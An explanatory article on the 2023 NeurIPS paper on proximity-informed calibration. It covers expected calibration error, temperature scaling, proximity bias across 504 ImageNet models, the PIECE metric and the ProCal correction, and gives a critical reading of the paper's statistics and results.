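# Proximity-Informed Calibration for Deep Neural Networks (Xiong et al., 2023)

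## Confidence, calibration and proximity

*Proximity-Informed Calibration for Deep Neural Networks* is a machine learning paper that Miao Xiong and six co-authors posted in June 2023. They presented it later that year as a spotlight poster at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. Xiong, Ailin Deng, Jiaying Wu, Shen Li and Bryan Hooi worked at the National University of Singapore, and Pang Wei Koh was at the University of Washington and Google. The paper lists no affiliation for the seventh author, Jianqing Xu.

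Xiong et al. (2023) report that image and text classifiers tend to be more overconfident about inputs that lie far from most of the data than about typical ones. They call this pattern proximity bias, and it remained after the usual corrections in most of the 504 image models they tested. They propose an error measure that detects this bias (PIECE) and a correction that reduces it (ProCal).

### From raw scores to confidence

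A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as photographs into kinds of animal or questions into topics. A neural network classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability, here 0.67, is its confidence.

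Nothing in this arithmetic guarantees that predictions made at 0.67 are right two times in three. Calibration is the requirement that they should be. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write it as

$$P(\hat{Y}=Y \mid \hat{P}=p)=p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0,1],$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted class, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. Of 100 predictions made at 0.8, 80 should be correct. The practical reason for wanting this is that people act on the number. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, point out that a model 95% confident in a wrong class gives false assurance and may go unquestioned, whereas high reported uncertainty gives a person the chance to step in.

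A 2005 study found that neural networks were typically well calibrated on two-class tasks. Guo and colleagues later compared LeNet, a small early design, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. The ResNet was more accurate, but its confidence was much higher than its accuracy. The researchers suggested a plausible cause, though they could not prove it. Training minimises a loss that shrinks as the model puts more probability on the correct class. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower the loss by becoming more confident about them. In one run, test error fell from 29% to 27% while the quality of the predicted probabilities got worse.

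To put a figure on miscalibration one has to group predictions, because a finite test set holds very few at exactly the same confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

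Take 1,000 predictions that fall into three groups:

| Predictions | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 300 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 200 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.010 |

The ECE is the sum of the last column, 0.065. The model is underconfident in the bottom row and overconfident in the other two, and the absolute value in the formula stops these errors from offsetting each other. Within a bin, however, the formula compares average confidence with average accuracy, so overconfidence on some samples can still cancel underconfidence on others.

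ECE has other weaknesses. It depends on the number of bins, which the researcher chooses (Guo's group and Xiong's both use 15). In *CalArena*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) note that such choices can affect the result enough to make comparisons between methods unreliable. A useless model can also have a low ECE. If 30% of patients have a disease, a model that outputs 0.3 for every patient is calibrated but does not distinguish between patients. Berta and colleagues therefore rank methods mainly by the Brier score, the squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes, which penalises both poor calibration and failure to distinguish between cases.

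### Correcting confidence after training

Post-hoc calibration leaves the trained network unchanged and learns a function that maps its outputs to better-calibrated ones. It fits this function on labelled examples held out from training. Most methods use either scaling or binning.

Temperature scaling, the best-known scaling method, divides every logit by one number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax. With $T=2$, the logits 2, 1 and 0 become 1, 0.5 and 0, and the confidence drops from 0.67 to 0.51. One chooses the $T$ that maximizes the likelihood of the true labels in the held-out set. Dividing by a positive number never changes the order of the logits, so the predicted class and the accuracy stay the same. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) proved that no other linear rescaling of the logits has this property, and they say temperature scaling is still the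 most popular way to calibrate a classifier. In the 2017 experiments, temperature scaling cut the ECE of the 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 from 16.53% to 1.26%.

Binning methods use observed frequencies instead. Histogram binning groups the held-out predictions by confidence and records the fraction in each bin that were correct. If 84% of predictions between 0.9 and 1.0 were correct, every later prediction in that range gets a confidence of 0.84. Isotonic regression chooses the bin boundaries and replacement values together, under the constraint that the values never fall as the original confidence rises. On the same ResNet, histogram binning reduced the ECE to 2.66% and isotonic regression to 4.99%. With more than two classes, the usual practice is to bin each class separately, which can change the predicted class.

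Berta and colleagues later compared dozens of methods in nearly 2,000 experiments on tabular and image data, a much larger test, and also found that smooth corrections beat binning. The binning methods ranked well on 15-bin ECE but often made the Brier score worse, so reporting only ECE would have made them look better than they were. On problems with several classes, the best method was not temperature scaling but a carefully regularised method that recombines the scores of all the classes.

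Temperature scaling, histogram binning and isotonic regression all correct confidence using only the classifier's output. None of them takes proximity into account, so two inputs with the same scores receive the same corrected confidence even if one is typical and the other is unusual.

### Errors that cancel

Xiong and colleagues show the consequence with a hypothetical model (Example 4.1) that gives every input a confidence of 0.7. Half the inputs come from a sparse region of the data, where the model is right with probability 0.5, and the other half come from a dense region, where it is right with probability 0.9. Its overall accuracy is 0.7, which matches its confidence, so the ECE is zero.

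So a model that gives every input a confidence of 0.7 passes the test perfectly even if this overstates its accuracy by 20 points on one half of the inputs and understates it by 20 points on the other. Histogram binning would not help, because it would put all the inputs into a single bin and replace their confidence with the bin's accuracy, which is also 0.7. Temperature scaling would shift the confidence of both halves in the same direction, which would reduce the error on one half and increase it on the other.

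Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) had already noticed the gap. In *Beyond calibration*, they describe a calibrated classifier that assigns a group of people a 0.6 risk of cancer. Sixty percent of them have cancer, but the group may consist of one subgroup in which everybody has it and another in which only 20% do. They call the error that remains after perfect calibration the *grouping loss*. Under the Brier score, it is the variance of the true probabilities among inputs that share a score. In Example 4.1 the probabilities of being right, 0.5 and 0.9, each lie 0.2 from their mean, so the variance is 0.04 even though the calibration error is zero.

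Nobody can observe the true probability for a single input, so Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound on how much it varies among inputs with the same score. They split those inputs into regions of the feature space and check whether the average outcome differs between regions. They find such differences in pretrained vision and language networks, notably when the test data came from a different source than the training data. This independently supports the general concern that inputs with the same score can have different true probabilities, but it does not show that proximity explains the differences.

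The general ideal is multicalibration, which means calibration within many subgroups at once. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim et al., 2017) introduced it as a standard of fairness. Its motivating example is a lender that predicts whether people will repay a mortgage. If the members of some community repay less often on average, and the lender's algorithm predicts that average rate for each of them, its predictions are calibrated over the community but still hurt every member who was likely to repay.

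Multicalibration rules this out for a chosen collection of subgroups. For every subgroup in the collection and every predicted value $v$, the members who received $v$ must have an average true probability within a small tolerance $\alpha$ of $v$. The collection cannot contain every possible subgroup, because that would require perfect prediction from limited data. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues restrict it to fairly large subgroups that a simple computation can identify, such as checking a combination of four attributes or running a shallow decision tree. Their algorithm repeatedly finds a subgroup where the predictions are miscalibrated and corrects them there.

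For years, industry made little use of multicalibration, partly because someone had to specify the subgroups by hand. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich et al., 2025) describes a version that doesn't require this and now runs in hundreds of production models at Meta. However, *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which models with ordinary calibration, such as isotonic regression, were better multicalibrated on some tasks than models that set aside part of their training data for a separate multicalibration step. Practitioners have to measure case by case whether ordinary calibration leaves serious errors in subgroups.

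Xiong and colleagues present their method as a "specific implementation" of the multicalibration ideal, with subgroups defined by proximity, and argue that such subgroups are easier to interpret and work with. These subgroups are also much coarser, because proximity ranks all inputs on a single scale, whereas the original definition allows a rich collection of overlapping subgroups. If two groups of patients lie in equally crowded regions, and a model is overconfident on one and underconfident on the other, grouping by proximity will not separate them and the errors will still cancel out.

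### Proximity

Proximity is a score for how crowded the neighbourhood of an input is:

$$D=e^{-\bar{d}}, \qquad \bar{d}=\frac{d_1+d_2+\dots+d_K}{K}$$

Here $d_1$ to $d_K$ are the distances from the input to its $K$ nearest neighbours, and $\bar{d}$ is their mean.

To compute an input's proximity, one passes the input through the network and records its features, which are the values in the penultimate layer, the last one before the logits. One then finds the $K$ examples in the held-out set whose features are nearest by Euclidean distance; the paper uses $K=10$. Proximity is the exponential of minus the average of these ten distances. A mean distance of 0 gives a proximity of 1, a mean distance of 0.3 gives 0.74, and a mean distance of 1.2 gives 0.30.

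The exponential maps distances of any size into the range from 0 to 1, which keeps a few very large distances from dominating later calculations. It preserves the ranking, so the input with the largest mean distance always has the lowest proximity. The score does not depend on the neighbours' labels, so it measures how close the neighbours are and not whether they belong to the same class. Because the features come from the network itself, the same photograph can have high proximity in one model and low proximity in another.

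The held-out set represents the whole data distribution. The training set would also work, but the held-out set is already available during calibration. For ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Xiong and colleagues used 25,000 held-out images. When they varied $K$ from 1 to 1,000 on one network, the calibration error after their correction fell at first, then began to rise once $K$ passed about 50. They recommend a value between 10 and 50, and attribute the rise to neighbourhoods that are no longer local. The size of the held-out set is consistent with that explanation, because it contains only about 25 images per class, so a neighbourhood of 50 usually has to include images from other classes. Replacing Euclidean distance with cosine similarity, or with a faster approximate search, made little difference.

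Low proximity is meant to identify inputs that the data under-represent. Xiong and colleagues' examples are rare diseases, minority populations and inputs from a source the model did not train on. They describe a hypothetical patient with dark skin whose risk of skin cancer is 40%. The data contain few similar patients, and the model reports 98% confidence that there is no cancer, when the right figure would be 60%. A clinic that referred only uncertain cases to a doctor would send this patient home, even though the model's average calibration might look excellent.

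The patient is hypothetical, but the disparity is real. The meta-analysis *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* pooled studies of such systems and found an AUROC 0.07 lower on darker skin. (AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen diseased case above a randomly chosen healthy one.) The evidence is limited, though. *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?*, a review of reviews, cites one count in which only one of 114 studies reported performance across all skin types. AUROC also measures only ranking, and a model can rank patients badly without being overconfident. Confirming the example would require showing that images of darker skin have low proximity in a diagnostic model's features and that the model is overconfident about them.

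## Proximity bias and how it is measured

A model can make more mistakes on unusual inputs without being overconfident about them, as long as its confidence drops to match. To demonstrate proximity bias, one therefore has to compare inputs that receive the same confidence. Xiong and colleagues call a model free of the bias if, at every confidence level $p$ and for any two proximities $d_1$ and $d_2$,

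$$P(\hat{Y}=Y \mid \hat{P}=p, D=d_1)=P(\hat{Y}=Y \mid \hat{P}=p, D=d_2).$$

A model has proximity bias if its predictions at 0.8 confidence are right 85% of the time in dense regions and 70% of the time in sparse ones. A model that reports 0.8 everywhere and is right 60% of the time everywhere is poorly calibrated but does not have proximity bias. A model that was more accurate in sparse regions at equal confidence would also count as biased. The finding that overconfidence falls on sparse regions comes from the experiments, not from the definition.

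Confidence and accuracy both fall as inputs become more isolated, but accuracy falls faster. The finding is easy to misread as saying that models are more confident about unusual inputs than about typical ones, and one sentence in the paper describes it that way. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that confidence drops from 0.90 in dense regions to 0.70 in sparse ones, while accuracy drops from 0.92 to 0.58. Confidence is lower on the unusual inputs, as it should be, but still exceeds accuracy by 12 points. The paper's opening example shows the same pattern. XCiT, a Transformer-based image classifier, was overconfident on the lowest-proximity tenth of ImageNet's validation images and underconfident on the highest-proximity tenth, yet it looked well calibrated on the full set.

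### The test on 504 models

To find out how common this is, Xiong and colleagues took 504 ImageNet classifiers from timm, a public library of trained image models, and ran the same procedure on each:

1. Rank the images by proximity, cut them into five groups of equal size, and keep only the highest and lowest groups.
2. Draw 10,000 images at random from the high-proximity group and pair each with the low-proximity image closest to it in confidence. Discard pairs whose confidences differ by more than 0.05.
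3. Do the same in the other direction, starting from 10,000 low-proximity images.
4. Pool the high-proximity images from both rounds into a set $B_H$ and the low-proximity images into a set $B_L$, and compare their accuracy.

The matching is necessary because high-proximity images have higher confidence on average. After it, the two sets have similar mean confidence, so a model without proximity bias should be about equally accurate on both. The bias index is the difference:

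$$\text{Bias index}=\text{Acc}(B_H)-\text{Acc}(B_L).$$

A Wilcoxon rank-sum test then tests whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. It normally checks whether the values in one group tend to rank above those in another, but here every value is either 1 (right) or 0 (wrong), so it amounts to comparing two accuracies.

More than 80% of the models had a p-value below 0.05. A Bonferroni correction, which limits false positives in repeated testing by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, lowered the threshold to about 0.0001, and 72% of the models were still below it. Most models had a bias index above zero, meaning that at the same confidence they were less accurate in sparse regions than in dense ones.

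Temperature scaling barely changed the index, and the bias also survived two more flexible corrections, ensemble temperature scaling and multi-isotonic regression. This is what one should expect of corrections that ignore proximity. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove the corresponding result for the grouping loss, which no recalibration can change if it always maps different scores to different scores. (With many classes, temperature scaling depends on all the logits and can slightly reorder the confidences, so the argument is only approximate.)

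### How far the test reaches

The p-values show that the bias is common, but not that it is large. If both pooled sets held 20,000 independent images and accuracy were around 75%, a gap of less than one percentage point would give a p-value of 0.05, and a gap of about 1.7 points would pass the Bonferroni threshold. But the images are probably not independent. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 images, so each fifth holds at most 10,000. Drawing 10,000 from a group and then adding partners from the same group almost certainly counts many images more than once, which makes the p-values too small. The bias index does not depend on independence and is the better guide, but it averages over all confidence levels, so a bias at high confidence could offset an opposite bias at low confidence.

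All 504 models were also tested on the same dataset. If some unusual ImageNet photographs have wrong labels, or show several objects of which only one counts as correct, most models will be marked wrong on those same photographs. The study is therefore closer to one large experiment on ImageNet than to 504 separate confirmations.

The models also don't share a measure of proximity, because each is tested in its own feature space. The lowest-proximity fifth of the images can therefore differ from one network to another. Splitting the images into fifths removes differences in the scale of the distances, but a gap between two networks' bias indices could still reflect differences in their feature spaces as well as in their confidence.

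Transformers had a higher bias index than convolutional networks, the older standard design for images. But more accurate models also tended to have a higher index, and the less accurate models were mostly convolutional. Xiong and colleagues point out that Transformers such as DeiT and SwinV2 stood out even among the more accurate models. This is some evidence for an effect of architecture, but the comparison does not hold accuracy fixed, and many Transformers in the library were first trained on datasets far larger than ImageNet. Showing that architecture is the cause would require comparing models that differ only in architecture.

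The paper proposes overfitting as the explanation for proximity bias. Accuracy on training images exceeded accuracy on validation images by 31.67 percentage points at low proximity and by 0.6 points at high proximity. This fits Guo and colleagues' account of overconfidence if networks memorise isolated training examples without learning much that carries over to new ones. However, the evidence is a correlation, and the gap must be small wherever validation accuracy is already high, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. A direct test would reduce overfitting during training and check whether the bias index falls.

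### Evidence from other measurements

Perez-Lebel and colleagues ran their grouping-loss estimator on 15 vision architectures trained on ImageNet, and their results are in some tension with the 504-model study. They found substantial grouping loss on artificially corrupted photographs and on ImageNet-R, which shows ImageNet's classes as paintings, toys, tattoos and origami. They found little or none on the ordinary ImageNet validation set. In their text experiment, a language model trained on five topics likewise showed grouping loss on five unseen topics but not on the familiar ones.

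Both results can hold if the bias on ordinary photographs is widespread but small, because grouping loss squares the differences. If accuracy at a given confidence is 6 points higher in one half of the inputs than in the other, each half lies 0.03 from the mean, and the squared difference is only 0.0009. Perez-Lebel and colleagues also searched for regions with a decision tree, which splits on one feature at a time and may miss a region that is sparse only when distance is measured across all features together. They also tested far fewer models. Still, the disagreement is a reason not to assume that a significant bias index on ImageNet means a serious error for the typical user. The risk appears greater when the inputs come from a new source.

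The closest independent support comes from a paper at the same 2023 conference. Yuksekgonul, Zhang and colleagues, in *Beyond Confidence*, studied atypicality, which is high where an input resembles little of the training data. They define it for an input $x$ as

$$a(x)=-\max_{y}\,\log P(X=x \mid Y=y).$$

An input is atypical if it would be improbable as a member of any class, even the one that fits it best. To estimate these probabilities, they fit a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution to each class in the network's penultimate layer. Atypicality therefore uses the training labels and depends on how far an input lies from the centre of a class, whereas proximity ignores labels and depends on the distance to the nearest individual examples. They also call rare classes atypical.

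Their most direct evidence is a grid that sorts predictions by both confidence and atypicality. When a ResNet-18's confidence was between 0.66 and 0.94, its overconfidence rose steadily from 4 points in the most typical fifth of predictions to 35 points in the most atypical. It rose in all the other confidence ranges too, though only from 7 to 9 points in the lowest. The test images mixed ordinary ImageNet photographs with ImageNet-R, so the atypical fifth probably contains many paintings and toys, and the grid overstates the effect for photographs alone.

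On ordinary ImageNet images they measured ECE within each fifth. One version replaced the Gaussians with the average distance to the five nearest training examples, which is almost the same quantity as proximity. For a ResNet-50 it gave:

| Fifth of the test images | ECE before correction | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Most typical | 0.029 | 0.016 |
| Second | 0.029 | 0.018 |
| Third | 0.029 | 0.021 |
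| Fourth | 0.046 | 0.028 |
| Most atypical | 0.076 | 0.039 |

Temperature scaling roughly halved the error in the top and bottom rows, but the most atypical images still had more than twice the error of the most typical. In some cases, using one temperature for all images makes calibration worse for some of them. With the Gaussian version on a ResNet-18, it cut the ECE of the most atypical fifth from 0.054 to 0.033 but raised that of the most typical fifth from 0.017 to 0.031. Unlike the bias index, these figures do not hold confidence fixed, and ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. Together with the grid, however, they make it unlikely that proximity bias is an artifact of Xiong and colleagues' matching procedure. The pattern also appeared outside ImageNet, for instance in a RoBERTa model that judges whether one sentence follows from another.

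Yuksekgonul and colleagues also prove that, for logistic regression on Gaussian data, average overconfidence increases with atypicality, and more so when training data are scarce. This supports the general pattern but does not explain proximity bias, because atypical inputs in that model are far from the centre, where logistic regression gives its most extreme predictions, while deep networks are less confident in sparse regions.

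In a case study relevant to the skin cancer example, they trained classifiers on Fitzpatrick17k, a set of clinical photographs with skin-tone labels, and compared three corrections: one temperature for everyone, a separate temperature for each skin-tone group, and a correction that varies with atypicality. Using separate temperatures gave nearly the same results as using one. The atypicality-based correction improved calibration and accuracy in every group. Its ECE was 0.072 in its worst group, close to the 0.062 that the other two achieved in their best. This suggests that atypicality captures something that skin tone alone does not, though the atypicality-based method also adjusts the score of each class, which could account for part of the gain. The darkest skin tones had only 555 calibration images.

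### PIECE

The bias index compares two extreme groups. To obtain a single error figure for all inputs, Xiong and colleagues extend ECE. Where ECE takes the gap between accuracy and confidence at each confidence level, the proximity-informed expected calibration error (PIECE) takes it at each combination of confidence and proximity:

$$\text{PIECE}=\mathbb{E}_{\hat{P},D}\Bigl[\,\bigl|P(\hat{Y}=Y \mid \hat{P},D)-\hat{P}\bigr|\,\Bigr].$$

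In Example 4.1, where the ECE is zero, the gap is 0.2 in both halves, so PIECE is 0.2.

PIECE can never be smaller than ECE. Write $e(p,d)$ for the signed error at confidence $p$ and proximity $d$, that is, accuracy minus confidence. Averaging $e(p,d)$ over all the inputs with confidence $p$ gives the overall signed error at that confidence. By Jensen's inequality, the absolute value of an average is at most the average of the absolute values:

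$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}_D[e(p,D)]\,\bigr|\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_D\bigl[\,|e(p,D)|\,\bigr].$$

Averaged over all confidence levels, the left side is ECE and the right side is PIECE. The two are equal when the errors at each confidence level never have opposite signs, because then no errors cancel out.

The condition for equality has a consequence that is easy to miss: PIECE can equal ECE in a model with strong proximity bias. Here are three models that give every input a confidence of 0.7, with half the inputs in sparse regions and half in dense ones:

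| Accuracy in sparse half | Accuracy in dense half | Accuracy difference | ECE | PIECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The model in the second row is overconfident everywhere, but three times as overconfident in sparse regions as elsewhere. The model in the third row is equally overconfident everywhere, so it has no proximity bias. Both models have the same ECE and the same PIECE. PIECE therefore measures total miscalibration without letting errors at different proximities cancel, and its excess over ECE is the amount that cancels in ECE. Measuring proximity bias itself requires the bias index. However, a PIECE of zero rules out proximity bias, because accuracy then equals confidence at every proximity.

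### How much of PIECE is chance

Applying the formula to real data requires binning. Xiong and colleagues sort the test images into 15 confidence bins with equal numbers of images, then divide each into 10 equally filled proximity bins. With 25,000 ImageNet test images, each of the 150 resulting bins holds about 167 images.

With only 167 images in a cell, chance can noticeably affect the observed accuracy. The paper gives no PIECE value for a perfectly calibrated model, but a rough estimate is possible. If the true accuracy in a cell is $a$ and the cell holds $n$ images, the observed accuracy varies around $a$ with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$, and its average absolute distance from $a$ is about 0.8 times that. With $n=167$, this distance is 0.025 for $a=0.8$ and 0.0135 for $a=0.95$, so a perfectly calibrated model would have a PIECE of about this size. With 15 bins instead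 of 150 cells, the value would be about a third as large.

Some of the ImageNet values lie in this range. Before any correction, a Vision Transformer (ViT) had an ECE of 0.012 and a PIECE of 0.020. Noise alone could produce this difference, so it doesn't show that ECE hides two-fifths of the model's error. Xiong and colleagues average over five random splits of the data, which reduces the variation in PIECE but doesn't remove its upward bias. Larger values are more reliable because chance adds little when the real gap in a cell is well above the noise. MLP-Mixer, another image classifier, had an ECE of 0.058 and a PIECE of 0.093 after parameterized temperature scaling, a difference that is hard to attribute to chance.

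The problem affects binned estimates in general. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated model a million times with 200 predictions each, and the usual 15-bin ECE was systematically large. They found that the bias is worst for perfectly calibrated models, so it is most troublesome when evaluating a correction that works. Choosing among three corrections by standard ECE gave the best one for only three of ten image models, compared with seven for a less biased estimator. ECE can also be too low, because errors still cancel within wide bins, and the best number of bins grows with the sample size.

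Comparisons of PIECE before and after a correction are more reliable, because both values come from the same images and cells and share roughly the same floor. If anything, they understate the improvement. At an accuracy near 0.8, removing a real gap of 0.02 from every cell would lower the expected PIECE only from about 0.030 to 0.025.

Better estimates are possible. Perez-Lebel and colleagues faced the same upward bias when estimating the grouping loss, and corrected for it by subtracting the variance that chance would create in each region. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) uses no bins. It fits a correction on one part of the data and measures how much the correction improves predictions on the rest, so its estimate is too low on average. A simple way to check PIECE for noise is to shuffle the proximity scores among images in the same confidence bin and compute it again. Any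 amount by which the shuffled PIECE still exceeds the ordinary binned error is noise.

Proximity is also only one way to divide the inputs. Yang, Zhan and Gan (2023), in *Beyond Probability Partitions*, define a partitioned calibration error. ECE and PIECE are both instances of it that split the data differently. They argue that an accurate model should be calibrated under any partition, and they train a function to find useful groups from the network's features and logits. Such groups could separate inputs that PIECE pools. But finer partitions leave fewer examples per cell, which makes the estimate noisier, so they need either more data or an estimator that corrects for chance.

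## How ProCal corrects confidence and how well it works

ProCal replaces a confidence score with an estimate of how often the model is right on inputs with that confidence and proximity. The original score can come from the network itself or from another correction method. ProCal returns only a new confidence for the class the network already predicted, so accuracy stays the same. It has two versions: density-ratio calibration for the continuous scores from scaling methods, and bin-mean-shift for the limited set of values from binning methods.

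### Density-ratio calibration

Imagine plotting every held-out prediction as a point, with confidence $p$ on one axis and proximity $d$ on the other. Let $f_{\text{right}}(p,d)$ be the density of the correct predictions around a point of this plot and $f_{\text{wrong}}(p,d)$ the density of the incorrect ones. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a new prediction at $(p,d)$ is right:

$$P(\text{right} \mid p,d)=\frac{f_{\text{right}}(p,d)\,P(\text{right})}{f_{\text{right}}(p,d)\,P(\text{right})+f_{\text{wrong}}(p,d)\,P(\text{wrong})}.$$

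Dividing the numerator and the denominator by $P(\text{right})$ gives the form ProCal uses:

$$P(\text{right} \mid p,d)=\frac{f_{\text{right}}(p,d)}{f_{\text{right}}(p,d)+r\,f_{\text{wrong}}(p,d)}, \qquad r=\frac{\text{number wrong}}{\text{number right}}.$$

(One sentence in the paper turns the ratio $r$ upside down, but the formula and the pseudocode have it this way round.)

If a model is right 80% of the time, $r=0.2/0.8=0.25$. At a point where the density of correct predictions is 2 and that of incorrect ones is 3, the new confidence is $2/(2+3\times 0.25)=0.73$. Incorrect predictions have the higher density here, but correct ones are four times as common overall, so a prediction at this point is still more likely to be right than wrong.

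ProCal estimates the two densities with kernel density estimation, which places a small Gaussian bump on each held-out point and averages the bumps. A standard rule sets their width at $1.06\,\hat{\sigma}\,n^{-1/5}$, where $\hat{\sigma}$ is the standard deviation of the data and $n$ is the number of points. For 20,000 correct predictions, the width is about 0.15 standard deviations. The method suits continuous scores. If histogram binning has already reduced the confidences to a few fixed values, the points lie on a few lines, and the bumps spread density into gaps where there are no predictions.

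### Bin-mean-shift

The second version sorts the held-out predictions into cells by confidence and proximity, as PIECE does. In each cell $B$ it compares the accuracy with the mean confidence and moves every score by a fraction $\lambda$ of the difference:

$$\hat{P}_{\text{new}}=\hat{P}+\lambda\,\bigl(\text{acc}(B)-\text{conf}(B)\bigr).$$

Suppose an input has a confidence of 0.92 and falls in a cell with a mean confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.70. Bin-mean-shift with the default $\lambda=0.5$ changes its confidence to $0.92+0.5\times(0.70-0.90)=0.82$. An input in the same cell that started at 0.88 ends at 0.78. Histogram binning on the same cell would give both inputs 0.70 and lose the difference between them. Bin-mean-shift keeps that difference, on the assumption that the original scores are usually informative and need only a small shift. The formula can give a result above 1,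 so an implementation has to cap it.

The reason for moving only part of the way is noise, which affects these small cells just as it affects PIECE's.

### What the theorem guarantees

Xiong and colleagues prove that bin-mean-shift cannot raise the Brier score when data are unlimited. The score falls by the average over cells of $(\text{acc}(B)-\text{conf}(B))^2$. The proof covers binary classification with $\lambda=1$ but not density-ratio calibration. It holds for any choice of cells, so it gives no reason to prefer proximity. Grouping by proximity helps only if it produces cells with larger gaps between accuracy and confidence than another grouping would. One can also apply bin-mean-shift repeatedly with different cells, much as the multicalibration algorithm corrects one subgroup after another, and each pass lowers the score or leaves it unchanged.

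The experiments use $\lambda=0.5$, which the theorem does not cover. The general case isn't in the paper, but it follows from the same algebra. Let $c$ be 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for an incorrect one, let $s$ be the old confidence, and let $g$ be the cell's gap, which is the mean of $c-s$ in that cell. The mean squared error in the cell after the shift is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(c-s-\lambda g)^2\bigr]=\mathbb{E}\bigl[(c-s)^2\bigr]-(2\lambda-\lambda^2)\,g^2.$$

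The gain is therefore $2\lambda-\lambda^2$ times the squared gap. With the default $\lambda=0.5$, this factor is 0.75, so the correction achieves three-quarters of the possible gain. In the cell above, where the gap is −0.20, the full correction would lower the squared error by 0.04, and the half correction lowers it by 0.03. The algebra also applies with more than two classes, as long as the score depends only on whether the top prediction was right.

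The half correction has an advantage when data are limited. If the estimated gap has sampling variance $v$, the expected gain becomes $(2\lambda-\lambda^2)g^2-\lambda^2 v$. Reducing $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.5 gives up a quarter of the noise-free gain but removes three-quarters of the loss from noise. For a cell of 167 held-out images with accuracy 0.8, the half correction does better than the full one when the true gap is below about 5 percentage points. Below about 1.8 points, even the half correction does more harm than good on average. Applying bin-mean-shift after a method that has already made the gaps small is therefore risky.

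A lower Brier score does not guarantee a lower ECE, because better separation of right answers from wrong ones can lower the Brier score even if calibration gets slightly worse.

### Results

Across the 504 ImageNet models, ProCal moved most bias indices close to zero, whereas temperature scaling left them almost unchanged. The table shows a selection of the detailed results that Xiong and colleagues give for a smaller set of models and datasets. Errors are in hundredths, so 4.85 means 0.0485.

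| Test data and model | Starting point | ProCal version | ECE before → after | PIECE before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist 2021, ResNet-50 | Raw confidence | Density-ratio | 4.85 → 0.78 | 4.91 → 1.51 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Temperature scaling | Density-ratio | 5.12 → 1.80 | 5.46 → 2.57 |
| Yahoo Answers Topics, RoBERTa | Temperature scaling | Density-ratio | 0.50 → 0.42 | 2.22 → 1.34 |
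| ImageNet-Sketch, ViT | Raw confidence | Density-ratio | 3.91 → 1.96 | 6.33 → 2.92 |
| ImageNet-Sketch, ViT | Multi-isotonic regression | Bin-mean-shift | 0.28 → 1.22 | 4.24 → 2.73 |
| ImageNet, ViT | Histogram binning | Bin-mean-shift | 4.69 → 6.88 | 7.32 → 7.76 |
| ImageNet-LT, ResNet-50 | Isotonic regression | Bin-mean-shift | 8.05 → 8.58 | 8.86 → 9.37 |

iNaturalist contains photographs of species, many of them rare, and ImageNet-LT is a version of ImageNet in which some classes have far fewer images than others. Yahoo Answers Topics asks a model to sort questions by subject. ImageNet-Sketch consists of 50,000 drawings of ImageNet's classes. For that test, the researchers fitted ProCal on ordinary photographs.

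The paper's claim that ProCal consistently improves existing methods is true of only one of its two versions, density-ratio calibration. In the 50 cases of that version in the paper's tables, ECE always fell and PIECE fell in 49, with a negligible rise in the other. In the 22 cases of bin-mean-shift, ECE fell in only 12 and PIECE in 18. The cases share models and data, so they are not independent trials, and the two versions were applied to different existing methods. One of these methods, multi-isotonic regression, often left an ECE of 1 or less, where noise can easily outweigh the gain from ProCal.

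It is harder to tell how much of the improvement comes from proximity. Density-ratio calibration is a flexible way to correct confidence, and it would reduce overconfidence even if proximity carried no information. The paper doesn't report results for density-ratio calibration on confidence alone, which would help show how much proximity adds. The closest substitute is multi-isotonic regression, which is also flexible but ignores proximity. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, multi-isotonic regression alone had an ECE of 1.03 and a PIECE of 1.98, both better than temperature scaling followed by ProCal. On iNaturalist, its PIECE was 1.63, compared with 1.51 for ProCal on raw confidence. The case for proximity is stronger on ImageNet-Sketch, where multi-isotonic regression alone had a PIECE of 4.24 and ProCal on raw confidence had 2.92.

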